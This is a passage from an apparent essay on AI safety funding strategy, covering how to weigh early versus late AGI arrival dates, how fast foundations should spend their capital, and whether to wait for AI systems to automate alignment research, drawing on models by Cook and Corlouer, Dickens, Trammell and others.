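- Improving the future that follows, for example by preventing a coup carried out with AI, raises *v*. It is worth the increase in *v* multiplied by *q*.

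Alignment and interpretability research mostly does the first, so its value depends on *v*, which may differ between dates. MacAskill and Taylor each estimated *v* for three scenarios, in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. To get *v*, they multiplied four probabilities, each of which assumes no takeover and good outcomes in the rows above it. Each cell gives Taylor's figure, then MacAskill's.

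| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people controlling nearly everything does not happen | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe, such as a great war or engineered pandemic | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| People with good enough values hold some power | 57% / 16% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| They reflect well and can bargain with others | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
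| Resulting value of the future | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.14 / 0.043 |

(Taylor's four figures for 2045 in fact multiply to 0.16. That narrows the gap with 2035 but leaves the order unchanged.)

Taylor and MacAskill both rate a 2035 arrival highest. They rate 2027 lower mainly because a small group could seize power more easily, and 2045 lower mainly because authoritarian governments, especially China's, would be more likely to control the technology. Preventing a takeover in 2035 is worth 1.29 times as much as preventing one in 2027 on Taylor's figures, and 1.54 times as much on MacAskill's. Someone who could cut takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario should therefore focus on the 2027 scenario only if they could cut the risk there by at least about 1.3 to 1.5 points.

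This correction is too small to close the gap in the earlier example, since multiplying the late figure of 0.045 by 1.54 gives 0.07, which is less than 0.1. The correction could still change the decision for someone whose two options were already close. MacAskill and Taylor think that whether it does depends on what the person has to offer.

An experienced researcher can start today, and if AGI is near there will be very few such people. MacAskill and Taylor find it plausible that these researchers can reduce risk by enough extra on short timelines to make up for the lower *v*. Money is harder to use quickly because it takes time to set up organisations and hire staff, so a foundation could not easily spend tens of billions of dollars effectively before the end of 2027. MacAskill and Taylor advise funders working on takeover risk to concentrate on scenarios closer to 2035. For work on improving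 the future after takeover has been avoided, they tentatively favour dates ten or more years away, when they expect *q* to be higher.

They deliberately left the probability of each date out of the comparison, so a funder still has to multiply each date's figure by its probability. They call some of their figures "illegible guesses" and say they could easily have ranked 2027 first if they had made the estimates on another day. Their distinction between kinds of resources is more reliable than the table, since it depends only on experienced people being scarce and money being slow to turn into research.

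### Planning for several dates at once

Ord starts by noting that well-informed people's forecasts differ by decades, and he thinks nobody is entitled to assume that their own side is right. Individual forecasts are broad too. When Ord wrote in March 2026, Kokotajlo's most likely year for AI that matches top experts at virtually every cognitive task was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would come by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord told the interviewer Robert Wiblin in August that his own median for transformative AI was still 2038, and that he couldn't rule out its arrival within nine months.

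Ord concludes that people should hedge against AI arriving early by giving that possibility somewhat more effort than its probability alone would justify, because the world will be least prepared then. They should also keep some projects that would be very valuable if AI arrives later. He thinks governments, universities and civil society do too little to hedge against early arrival. AI safety specialists may have too few projects suited to a later arrival, and may have gone from hedging against early AI to betting on it, but he isn't sure, because nobody can easily see the field's whole portfolio.

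One way to choose the balance is to multiply each date's probability by its leverage and rescale the results to add up to 100%. The table does this for Kokotajlo's March forecast, grouped by US presidential term, using two illustrative sets of leverage figures. In one, leverage is doubled before 2029 and halved after 2037. In the other, it is 50% higher from 2029 to 2037, roughly as MacAskill and Taylor might advise a funder.

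| Arrival | Probability | Weight if early leverage is high | Weight if middle leverage is high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before January 2029 | 28% | 48% | 23% |
| January 2029 to January 2033 | 35% | 30% | 42% |
| January 2033 to January 2037 | 13% | 11% | 16% |
| Later | 24% | 10% | 19% |

Modest disagreement about leverage doubles or halves the weight on the first period, so dividing effort requires an estimate of leverage as well as a probability for each arrival date.

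Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, suggests the simpler rule of planning around the 30th percentile of one's timelines, the date by which one thinks there is a 30% chance that AGI will have arrived. Delaney finds the reasons for favouring early dates slightly stronger than those for favouring late ones. One reason for favouring early dates is that switching from a short plan to a long one is easier than the reverse, since a late arrival leaves time to make a new plan. Work that has to be done in sequence is an exception.

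The choice also depends on how dangerous someone thinks AI is, so two people with the same timelines could choose opposite projects. Delaney argues that if catastrophe is unlikely overall, most of the remaining danger probably lies in scenarios where AGI arrives unusually early, so people should work on those. If catastrophe is very likely, humanity may survive mostly in scenarios where AGI arrives late, and preparing for those may do more good.

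The 30th-percentile rule gives very different dates for different forecasters. Under Kokotajlo's March forecast, the date was early 2029. Ord gives transformative AI a 20% chance of arriving within five years and a 50% chance by 2038, so his 30th percentile falls in the early or mid-2030s. A four-year programme could finish in time for Ord's date but not for Kokotajlo's.

### Long programmes and new researchers

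A programme that produces nothing useful until it is complete has to be valuable enough to make up for the risk that AGI arrives first. If it has an 80% chance of finishing before AGI, the completed programme has to be at least 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as valuable as an alternative that is useful immediately.

| Forecast | Programme finishes | Chance it is in time | Times as valuable it must be |
|---|---|---|---|
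| Ord, March 2026 | Within five years | 80% | 1.25 |
| Erdil, in Patel, November 2026 | By the end of 2028 | About 80% | 1.25 |
| Kokotajlo, in Ord, March 2026 | By January 2033 | 37% | 2.7 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | By the end of 2027 | 35–65% | 1.5–2.9 |

The rows are only roughly comparable, because the forecasts are for different levels of AI and the last assumes that nobody substantially slows development. They still illustrate Ord's point that a good project can remain worthwhile despite a long delay. He applied the calculation to writing a book, which takes about five years to have much effect, and found that it lost only a fifth of its value. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to have much effect, it remains the best about half the time after they allow for AI timelines.

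Cotton-Barratt's crowding argument raises the standard a long programme has to meet. In the example with logarithmic returns, a short project whose results last until the late date is worth 0.145 per unit, while a long programme that helps only at the late date is worth 0.045, so the long programme would have to be more than three times as productive to compete. A programme with unavoidable sequential steps can meet that standard, because later researchers won't have time to do those steps. A programme that is long only because it has few staff probably can't, and a funder would do better to hire more people or postpone it.

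The value of training depends even more on when AGI arrives. Someone who trains for one year can do two years of research if AGI arrives in three years, and eleven if it arrives in twelve, which is Ord's median. Someone who takes a five-year PhD can do none in the first case and seven in the second. At Ord's median date, the PhD therefore has to make a researcher more than one and a half times as productive to match the one-year training, before allowing for the chance that AGI comes earlier. Forethought likewise expects outreach to school and university students to be worth much less on a 2027 timeline than on a 2035 or 2045 one.

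Funders who follow MacAskill and Taylor would spend money with 2035 in mind and leave experienced researchers to work on earlier arrival dates. But training programmes need those same researchers as teachers. Paying for a hundred more places may take mentors away from urgent projects, and so set back preparation for early arrival by more than the budget shows. Short courses that need few senior staff avoid much of this problem.

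### The weakness of the inputs

All of these calculations use guessed probabilities. In Cotton-Barratt's direct-value model, early work is worth 0.12 times as much as late work if every input is set to the lowest estimate he collected, and 153 times as much if every input is set to the highest. No single person gave all the lowest or all the highest estimates, but Cotton-Barratt acknowledged that switching from one person's estimates to another's could reverse the conclusion. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, describes his plan for a follow-up project to estimate the inputs properly, partly by checking how well people in the past had predicted which precautions would help.

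Forecasters' estimates are not stable either. In April, Greenblatt almost doubled his probability that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2028, from about 15% to just under 30%, in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026). He called his guesses "pretty reflectively unstable". The same month, Kokotajlo moved his median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 after only three months, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported slightly shorter timelines in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and felt "somewhat more confident". They interpreted METR's report as showing that an acceleration was under way by November, though even the most aggressive version of their model gave this less than a 4% chance.

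Since *p*ᵢ/*x*ᵢ is proportional to the probability, doubling the probability of early arrival, as Greenblatt did, doubles the apparent value of early work. A funder who rearranged a five-year programme after each such revision would be unlikely to finish it. It is probably better to set the balance between early and late work for a year or more at a time, and to change it sooner only if new evidence would alter the decision under several different forecasts.

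Averaging many forecasts helps only if their errors are at least partly independent. The errors Todd found were mostly in the same direction. The experts, the superforecasters, the public and Todd himself had all expected too little progress, and company leaders were almost alone in being slightly too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the prize problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations, in September 2026. A broad range of dates gives some protection against shared errors, but the experts' range can itself be too early or too late.

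Funders who share the same beliefs can also overcrowd one date. In the worked example, one funder should add about 1.2 units to the early case. If ten funders read the same report and each add that much without consulting one another, the total rises from 1 unit to about 13. The next early unit is then worth less than 0.008, about a sixth as much as a late one. Funders therefore need to know what the others are doing, which Ord found hard to find out.

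A simpler mistake is to treat the most likely date as certain. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a detailed scenario for AI's near future, and many readers took its title as a firm prediction. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note explaining that 2027 had been the year they considered most likely and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

METR's report has made planning for a single date more attractive again. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) puts the median for superintelligence at perhaps early 2028. He urges most non-technical people in AI safety, and plausibly many technical ones, to choose work that could produce results within 6 to 12 months. Most of that work aims to slow or pause AI development, though Jurkovic wants some people to stay on alignment. This is reasonable advice for the next person to change jobs if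 few others are doing such work. If everyone followed it, nobody would be preparing for a late arrival, including one caused by the pause itself.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers a plan bad if it needs AGI to come after 2027, or if it has no fallback in case AGI takes longer. A five-year interpretability programme that delivers nothing until its last year fails the first test. If the same team releases usable tools every few months while working on the deeper theory, it has something to offer whether AGI arrives early or late.

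## How fast a funder should spend its money

After a foundation decides how to weigh early and late AGI arrival dates, it still has to decide how much of its capital to spend this year. Money it keeps will usually grow and can fund more research later, but any money still unspent when AGI arrives will have funded none. Published estimates of the best spending rate range from about 1% to 35% of capital a year.

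### A two-year example

Suppose a funder has a fund *K* and two chances to spend it, this year and next. It spends *x* now and invests the rest, which grows at a rate *r*. With probability *h*, AGI arrives in between and next year's spending comes too late. Suppose also that a year's research output is the square root of that year's spending, so four times the money buys twice the research. The research the funder can expect to have before AGI is:

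√*x* + (1 − *h*)√((1 + *r*)(*K* − *x*))

One more dollar spent now adds 1/(2√*x*). One more dollar saved adds (1 − *h*)√(1 + *r*)/(2√(*K* − *x*)). The best plan makes these equal, which gives:

*x*/*K* = 1 / (1 + (1 − *h*)²(1 + *r*))

If money grows by 7%, the funder should spend 48% of its money now if there is no chance of AGI arriving, 54% if the chance is 10%, and 66% if it is 30%. Even a large risk of being too late does not justify spending everything at once, because the last dollars of a very big budget buy little.

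Real funders have more than two years to spend their money. If *h* and *r* stay the same indefinitely, the best share to spend each year is 1 − (1 − *h*)²(1 + *r*). If output grows with the logarithm of spending instead, the best share is *h*. Investment growth then doesn't affect the share, because a 7% larger budget adds the same amount of research whether the budget is large or small.

| Chance of AGI each year | Growth of capital | Best yearly share, square-root returns | Best yearly share, logarithmic returns |
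|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 7% | Nothing | 3% |
| 5% | 7% | 3% | 5% |
| 10% | 7% | 13% | 10% |
| 10% | 20% | 3% | 10% |
| 30% | 7% | 48% | 30% |

In the top row the square-root formula gives a negative number, which means that it always pays to wait another year.

The example leaves out several things that affect how fast a funder should spend. Research goes out of date, and early results can make later ones cheaper. Other people fund research too. Some steps have to happen in order, a funder may run out of good projects, and money may still be worth something after AGI. The example also treats capital growth as unrelated to the arrival of AGI, which is a poor assumption for anyone who owns shares in AI companies.

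### Cook and Corlouer's model

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, built a model that includes several of these things. They imagine one funder who controls all the money available for reducing risk from AI and wants to maximise the chance that AGI goes well. The funder has three stocks. Money, *M*, grows at a rate *r*. Research, *R*, covers technical knowledge, skilled researchers and safe models. Influence, *I*, is the funder's control over how companies develop AI, whether through personal contacts or legislation. Each year the funder spends *a* on research and *b* on influence. With Cook's best guesses for the inputs, the yearly changes are:

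- Money: *rM* − *a* − *b*
- Research: *a*⁰·³ − 0.03*R*
- Influence: *c* × *b*⁰·² × *I*⁰·³ − 0.25*I*

The small exponents on *a* and *b* mean steep diminishing returns, so doubling a year's research budget produces only 23% more new research. Existing research loses 3% of its value a year, while half of existing influence is gone in under three years. Having some influence makes it easier to get more, but *c* falls over time as other groups compete for the attention of the same companies and politicians.

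Research and influence combine into a measure of preparedness, *S*, in which each can partly replace the other. If AGI arrives when preparedness is *S*, the chance of success is:

1 / (1 + e^(−*l*(*S* − *S*₀)))

This is an S-shaped curve. Preparation adds little at first, a lot around *S*₀, and little again once success is likely. The parameter *l* sets how steep the middle is. Cook and Corlouer average the chance of success over all possible arrival dates, with a 2% yearly discount for other catastrophes that could make the work useless. They then search numerically for the spending plan with the highest average.

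The funder starts with $4 billion, which grows 20% a year at first and close to 8.5% a year a decade later. Cook and Corlouer tried three median dates for AGI and three levels of difficulty. If AGI had arrived in 2022, the chance of success would have been 25%, 10% or 4%, depending on the difficulty. The table gives the average share of capital that the funder should spend each year up to 2030.

| Difficulty | AGI median 2030 | AGI median 2040 | AGI median 2050 |
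|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

Cook and Corlouer gave more than one figure for the two later hard cases. They estimated that funders were spending at most 3% of their money a year at the time, and tentatively concluded that funders should spend at least 5%, and in some cases up to 35%.

Whether a harder problem calls for faster or slower spending depends on when AGI arrives. A funder facing a hard problem starts on the flat left-hand part of the S-curve, where a little more preparation hardly helps. If AGI is decades away, the funder can let its money grow until it can afford to reach the steep part. If AGI is due in 2030, there is no time for that, and the funder has to spend quickly.

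In most cases, the best plan did 5–15% better than spending only the interest. Compared with spending a flat 4% a year, it gained between 2% (hard, 2050) and 39% (medium, 2030). These gains are relative to a discounted chance of success that was about 32% with the default budget, so a 15% improvement is worth about four percentage points. A budget ten times as large raised that chance to 67%. The size of the budget therefore mattered far more than when the funder spent it. *Effective Altruism Spending Strategies* (Irlam, 2017) used a different method on several causes and found gains of 19–29% over a constant rate, which Irlam considered only moderately important.

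Several other inputs changed the best spending rate. A higher yearly discount, a larger starting fund and more gently diminishing returns all favoured faster spending. Spending was also faster when research could not easily replace influence, because the funder started with little influence and had to buy it quickly. Slower growth of capital lowered the best rate, the opposite of what happens in the square-root example. This is probably because a funder who expects to be much richer in ten years gains little from saving even more until then. Making research very sequential or very easy to divide also raised spending above the default case. Cook and Corlouer had not expected this for sequential research and left it unexplained, so their model is of little use in assessing the serial-depth argument.

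A month later, Cook replaced the single best guesses with ranges for nearly every input and looked for a policy that did well across all of them. The best constant rate was 4–6% a year. If the rate could change once, in 2030, the best plan was about 8% before that and 6% after. Cook warned that he had run few samples. Still, these rates are far below 35%, which is right only for a funder who is fairly sure that AGI is near and that the problem is hard.

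### Objections to the model

The model has about 40 adjustable inputs. Cook, who chose the values, wrote that he had spent "at least five minutes thinking about each, sometimes no more". He and Corlouer thought the model's biggest weakness was that it could represent research outside the funder's control only crudely. The funder's timing hardly matters if outsiders will do most of the research anyway.

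The economist Philip Trammell thought this kind of model was on the right track for someone who controls the whole safety budget. A funder who controls only part of it has to consider how other funders will react, which turns the problem into a game that is much harder to solve. Cook replied that AI safety funders have similar enough goals to be modelled as a single funder.

Trammell also found errors that he considered large enough to make the numbers unreliable. One concerned the "fire alarm", an optional period just before AGI when the funder knows AGI is coming and spends heavily. Cook and Corlouer had reported that a six-month alarm improved the funder's prospects by 36% and a one-year alarm by 56%. But the value of this late spending depended on whether the model counted money in dollars or in millions of dollars, which should make no difference. Cook later acknowledged the problem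 but had not recomputed the results. The error doesn't affect the table above, because those cases have no fire alarm.

Other readers doubted that anyone could spend so much so fast. The model assumes an endless supply of projects whose quality declines gradually. One reader wondered whether funders had already paid for everything worth paying for, or whether a sudden rise in spending would do harm by giving them a reputation for waste. Cook and Corlouer partly agreed. They noted that funders were short of people to assess grants, and that a grant that creates a new organisation can increase how much money the field can use later. The model includes neither of these factors.

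Their second model divides resources into things that grow, such as skills, people and trust, and direct work that soon goes out of date, such as applying safety methods to current systems. In this model, the funder's effort on direct work peaks *after* the single most likely date for AGI. One reader asked whether such an odd result was a reason to reject the model altogether.

The AGI dates follow a log-normal curve, which peaks early and has a long tail. When the median is 2040, the most likely single year is about 2027, so spending can peak after that year and still peak well before the median. The funder waits because its resources grow by at least 20% a year, faster than the yearly probability of AGI falls after 2027. A stronger objection is that the curve starts from zero and so gives almost no weight to the first few years. Cook and Corlouer acknowledged that giving those years more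 weight would raise early spending.

### The case for slower spending

Michael Dickens, who writes about how to give effectively, found much lower spending rates with a simpler model. In his model, a funder decides once a decade how much to spend on safety research and invests the rest. Nobody knows how much research will be enough. If the total falls short when AGI arrives, everyone dies; otherwise, the funder gains a benefit equal to the logarithm of the money it has left.

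| Median date for AGI | Best rate of spending |
|---|---|
| Ten years away | 5% a year for the first decade, then 1–2% |
| About 2050 | At most 3% a year |
| A hundred years away | Nothing for 50 years, then about 1% a year |

So earlier AGI calls for faster spending, but never more than 5% a year. Dickens still thought it more likely than not that people funding work on the long-term future were spending too slowly.

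Trammell defends saving on much longer timescales in Wiblin, Lempel and Harris (2020), *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’ …*. He argues that at a 7% return, money doubles about every ten years and multiplies roughly a thousandfold in a century. Interest rates are high partly because most people are impatient, so anyone who values the future as much as the present earns a good return by waiting. Later donors will also know more. The present is unlikely to be the moment when money can do the most good, so a patient donor should be ready to give at a better one. The Patient Philanthropy Fund, which Trammell helped to develop, is a small example of this approach. It began with $1 million, with a goal of raising $100 million (Inside Philanthropy, 2021).

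Trammell's rule of thumb is the logarithmic formula from the two-year example. At a typical moment in history, patient donors should spend a share of their assets each year equal to that year's chance of losing the use of them through human extinction, confiscation or a change in the fund's values. He guessed that donors in the effective altruism movement, which seeks the most beneficial uses of money and time, were spending about 5%, and thought this a little high. He also saw about a one-in-three chance that he would come to favour less saving within five years.

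He made an exception for AI. If transformative AI is likely within about a decade, he agreed that donors have an important opportunity that will soon pass, and should take it. If it is likely to arrive later, he found the answer unclear, because AI could make everyone rich and philanthropy pointless, or could let the same money do far more good.

### Why the answers differ

The main difference between the models is the value they give to money left over after AGI. Dickens's model gives it some value, while Cook and Corlouer's gives it none. An earlier version of Dickens's model also gave it none, and its funder spent much faster, in some conditions spending everything at once. Cook thinks that capital will most likely be useless after AGI. Even if capital keeps its value, a foundation whose only aim is to make AGI safe is right to give leftover money no value. One that also wants to cure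 diseases or reduce poverty has more reason to save some.

They also disagree about what happens when a funder spends a great deal in one year. Dickens assumes that any sum can turn into research immediately, so the only risk of waiting until AGI is close is that it arrives before the funder has spent the money. Cook and Corlouer assume steeply diminishing returns, so a large late budget buys little and the funder has to spread its spending over many years. Their assumption is more realistic, because researchers need training and some results depend on earlier ones.

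Part of the gap comes from different assumptions about how fast a fund's capital grows. When capital grows at 20% a year, a funder can spend 18% and still end the year richer. Dickens's figures of 3–5% are for a fund that grows mainly through ordinary investment returns. When Cook and Corlouer tested slower growth, the best spending rate fell but stayed above what funders were actually spending.

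Trammell disagrees with them more about AI than about method. If his rule counts the arrival of AGI as one way a fund can stop being useful, a 10% yearly chance of AGI calls for spending at least 10% a year. The 1% figure applies only to someone who thinks AGI is remote or that their money would still be useful after it arrives.

In *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, Trammell (2021) also studied what happens when donors with different levels of patience support the same cause. He found that, in the simplest cases, patient donors spend nothing early on and impatient donors spend nothing later, because in each period the other group is already paying. The best spending rate for one foundation can therefore be very different from the best rate for all foundations combined. *Some takes on patient philanthropy* points out that a small donor saving for an exceptional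 opportunity also adds little if a large funder will still have money when it comes. In the same piece, Cook remained confident that AI risk funders should spend faster.

### What has changed since 2022

When Cook and Corlouer wrote, the median forecast for AGI on the forecasting site Metaculus was 2040, with a 25% chance that it would arrive before 2030. Some forecasters now expect it much sooner. The table converts each of four forecasts from earlier sections into a rough yearly chance and applies the formulas above, assuming 7% growth.

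| Forecast | Chance per year | Best yearly share, square-root returns | Best yearly share, logarithmic returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | 2% | Nothing | 2% |
| Ord, March 2026 | 4% | 1% | 4% |
| Kokotajlo, March 2026 | 11% | 15% | 11% |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | 35–65% | 55–87% | 35–65% |

The forecasts are for different levels of AI, and the formulas assume a constant yearly chance, so only the broad pattern is meaningful. A funder who accepts the experts' dates could defend the 3% spending rate that seemed too low in 2022, while one who agrees with Lifland and colleagues should try to spend most of their money within a year or two.

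With logarithmic returns, a funder who can't choose between these forecasts should spend a share equal to one divided by the expected number of years in which spending still helps, counting this one, rather than average the rates. A funder certain of having two years should spend half its money now. If it gives even odds to two years and to twenty, the expected number is eleven and the share is only 9%. Square-root returns with 7% growth also give about 9%. The rate is this low because the funder might need money for all twenty years. But this calculation values research equally in every year. The rate should be higher if the first results are worth the most, as Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic model implies.

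**Capital tied up in AI companies.** In 2022, Cook and Corlouer attributed more than half of the effective altruism movement's estimated $32 billion to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed weeks later. Much of the money that donors now intend for AI safety is in shares of AI companies, above all Anthropic. *Reasons to sell frontier lab equity to donate now* advises these donors to sell most of those shares soon and donate the proceeds. The shares are likely to rise fastest if AGI is near, when there would be least time to spend the money. Other donors own the same shares, so if the price rises sharply, everyone will have more to give and each dollar will achieve less.

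In the two-year example, suppose AGI has a 30% chance of arriving next year. If it does, the shares triple, and otherwise they grow by 10%. The average return is 67%, and a donor who puts that into the formula will spend 55% now. But if the shares triple, the gain comes too late to pay for research, so the donor should count only the 10% return and spend 65% now.

One reader of the post defended waiting, using hypothetical numbers. Suppose a dollar for today's best project is worth as much as $1.70 for the same project in a year. A donor who expects to find something better by then might be equally happy with $1.40 to spend on any project. The donor would then need a return of 40%, rather than 70%, to justify waiting. This is a fair allowance for learning, but others in the discussion pointed out that much of what people know next year will come from projects funded now.

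Funding may soon grow much faster than the supply of good projects. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (PierreChuzeville, 2026) models a sudden rise in 2028, when Anthropic's founders and the OpenAI Foundation might be able to sell shares. In the central scenario, yearly funding jumps from $0.41 billion to $6.84 billion, but the field can use only $0.92 billion of it well. The field can't absorb the full amount until 2033, by which time about $20 billion has had to wait or go elsewhere. Chuzeville calls this a scenario, not a forecast, and it depends heavily on guesses about share prices and what the owners will do.

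If something like it happens, donors who save their money until 2028 will have to queue with others for projects to fund, whereas money spent before then can train researchers and start the organisations that later donors will want to fund. This follows the logic of Trammell's paper, in which patient donors leave the early years to impatient ones. Here, many of the richest donors can't spend early even if they want to, so funding the early years is left to donors who have cash now.

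*We need unhobbled donors* (2026) reaches the same conclusion and suggests that Anthropic employees borrow against their future giving. Its author works on field-building and policy, two of the areas that would benefit. The essay also claims that giving too early does little harm compared with giving too late. That is plausible for a modest increase, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such arguments can justify almost any amount of precautionary spending. Money spent on weak projects in 2026 will not be available for better ones in 2030.

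Two models from October 2026 deal with the related choice of when AI developers should devote computing power to safety. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), safety knowledge gained early protects more of the period that follows, but loses more of its value before later AI models arrive. Later work is more productive because stronger models are available, but waiting is worthwhile only if this makes up for the protection lost in the meantime. In one scenario with a 75% chance of catastrophe, a developer with a 12-month lead pauses for all 12 months and moves its research computing to safety. Pausing when AI first automates coding cuts the risk to 15%, and no later start gives a lower risk.

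*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) divides a developer's computing power between safety, research and customers over 12 months. The best plans move computing power from customers to safety work, mostly at the beginning. With the standard budget, this achieves nearly all of the possible gain, and cutting research as well adds little. Neither model includes a fund that earns interest, so they are evidence about when safety work is most productive, not about whether a foundation should save. They suggest that the best time for safety work can be early in the final stretch, even when better tools are coming.

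Spending around 10% of capital a year seems reasonable for a funder who takes both early and late dates seriously, and more if it can find good projects that would otherwise have to wait for the money expected in 2028. A funder can spend faster without making shorter grants by giving a research group five years' money at once and letting it invest what it doesn't yet need, much as Bouchard (2025), in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, imagines poor people investing cash gifts. *We need unhobbled donors* observes that funders can seldom promise long-term support, which makes it riskier to start an organisation. A group that already has five years' money can start a slow programme without having to show results in time for next year's grant.

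## Whether to wait for AI systems to do the research

If AI systems can do alignment research by 2028, they might finish what remains of a five-year research programme in a few months, and its funder may wish it had spent the money on something else. OpenAI founded its Superalignment team in 2023 on a plan to have AI systems do alignment research. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues call this approach a leading proposal for aligning superintelligence. Under this proposal, developers would use AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on a computer, to build up evidence that each new generation of agents is safe. They would gradually automate more of the research, and hand over the main responsibility for it once agents outperform people at every relevant task.

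Someone could support that plan and still want to spend heavily today. To get from the plan to a case for postponing foundational research, a funder needs five premises:

1. AI will soon supply far more research labour than people do.
2. It will do so before AI becomes too dangerous for the research to help.
3. People will be able to trust the results, or check them.
4. AI companies will give the research enough time and computing power.
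5. The AI systems will not need today's human work as a starting point.

Someone who gives each of the five premises an 80% chance, assuming the ones above it hold, should give all five together about a 33% chance. AI labour could still be very useful if one of the premises failed, but it would be a weaker reason to wait.

### What share of the work people would do

Suppose that 1,000 people work on alignment for three years, and AI then does 20,000 researcher-years of work in one year. People will have done 3,000 of the 23,000 researcher-years, or 13%. If human and AI work simply add together, leaving out the human work loses 13% of the total and probably a smaller share of the benefit.

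Suppose, following Cotton-Barratt's model of logarithmic returns, that the problem needs somewhere between 100 and a million researcher-years, with each factor of ten equally likely. AI labour alone would then give a 57.5% chance of solving it. Adding three years of work by a thousand people would raise this to 59%, a gain of only 1.5 percentage points.

If usable AI labour never arrives, the same human work gives a 37% chance of success where there would otherwise have been none. A funder who is 90% sure that the AI labour will arrive should still value today's human work at about 5 percentage points, of which 3.7 are insurance against the 10% chance that it doesn't.

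The human work could also help the AI systems use their time better. If they would otherwise waste a quarter of it on dead ends that people could have identified beforehand, avoiding those would save 5,000 researcher-years, more than the people put in. The value of the human work depends on whether the later work needs it, so the 13% is a poor guide to that value.

### How much research AI systems do now

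OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that in mid-August 2026, coding agents at the company ran for 3.1 working days for every day that someone in the research organisation worked. Before June, the agents' total running time had been less than the total time people worked. Running time measures how much the agents were used, so this does not mean that they did three times as much research as people. The company judged that it had an "automated research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

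OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimates that in October the company's agents completed without help 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Their success varied widely by type of task. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that they succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of the coding tasks for inference, which means running a trained model to produce answers.

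Researchers presumably delegate the tasks they think an agent can manage, so agents would probably do worse on a random sample of research work. Projects also consist of many tasks. If five of these two-to-four-hour tasks had to succeed in a row, and failures were independent, agents would get through all five unaided about 2% of the time. In practice, according to OpenAI's September figures, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months.

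OpenAI also sorted its agents' output into six phases of research: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Agents did more in every phase in August than in January. They wrote research code, watched training runs and solved technical problems so well that one team stopped holding office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. High-level planning remained a minimal fraction of their output, and people still set the priorities and judged which ideas and results to pursue. Foundational research depends unusually heavily on those decisions, so these figures are better evidence that AI can automate engineering than that it can develop a theory of agency.

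METR's investigation at Anthropic supports the same conclusion. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at 1.9 times the rate between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). However, Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that such contributions could come soon, and METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, as Lorica notes.

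Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, thinks the doubling implies a much larger effect on individual researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons as follows. Models improve through more computing power and through better methods. If only the methods are improving faster, they must be improving at about two to three times the old rate for overall progress to double. Finding better methods takes labour *L* and computing power for experiments *C*. If the two matter equally, then:

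rate of discovery ∝ √(*L* × *C*)

If *C* keeps growing as before, making discoveries two to three times as fast takes four to nine times the labour. Easy discoveries also run out sooner at that rate, so Cotra estimates, with great uncertainty, that it would currently take about ten times the labour. Anthropic staff informally estimated about twelve times.

Cotra compares this tenfold speed-up to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside. That would be better than having ten times as many colleagues, because it would also shorten the steps that people have to take one after another. Four years of such steps would take less than five months, which no amount of hiring could achieve. This is the best reason to think that AI could rescue a long programme that people started too late. But Cotra derived the tenfold figure from progress on well-specified tasks, using several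 assumptions, and nobody has measured a similar speed-up in a field where researchers are still looking for the right concepts.

The first premise therefore looks likely for experiments and engineering, but unproven for conceptual work. Funders may not get a clear signal when that changes. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

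### How long the useful period might last

AI labour helps only if there is a period in which AI is good at alignment research but not yet too dangerous. Some evidence suggests that this period has begun. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

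The example above assumed a full year of AI labour. With the same workforce and a shorter period, people's share of the total rises quickly:

| Length of the useful period | Researcher-years from AI | Share done by people |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 20,000 | 13% |
| Six months | 10,000 | 23% |
| Three months | 5,000 | 38% |
| One month | 1,667 | 64% |

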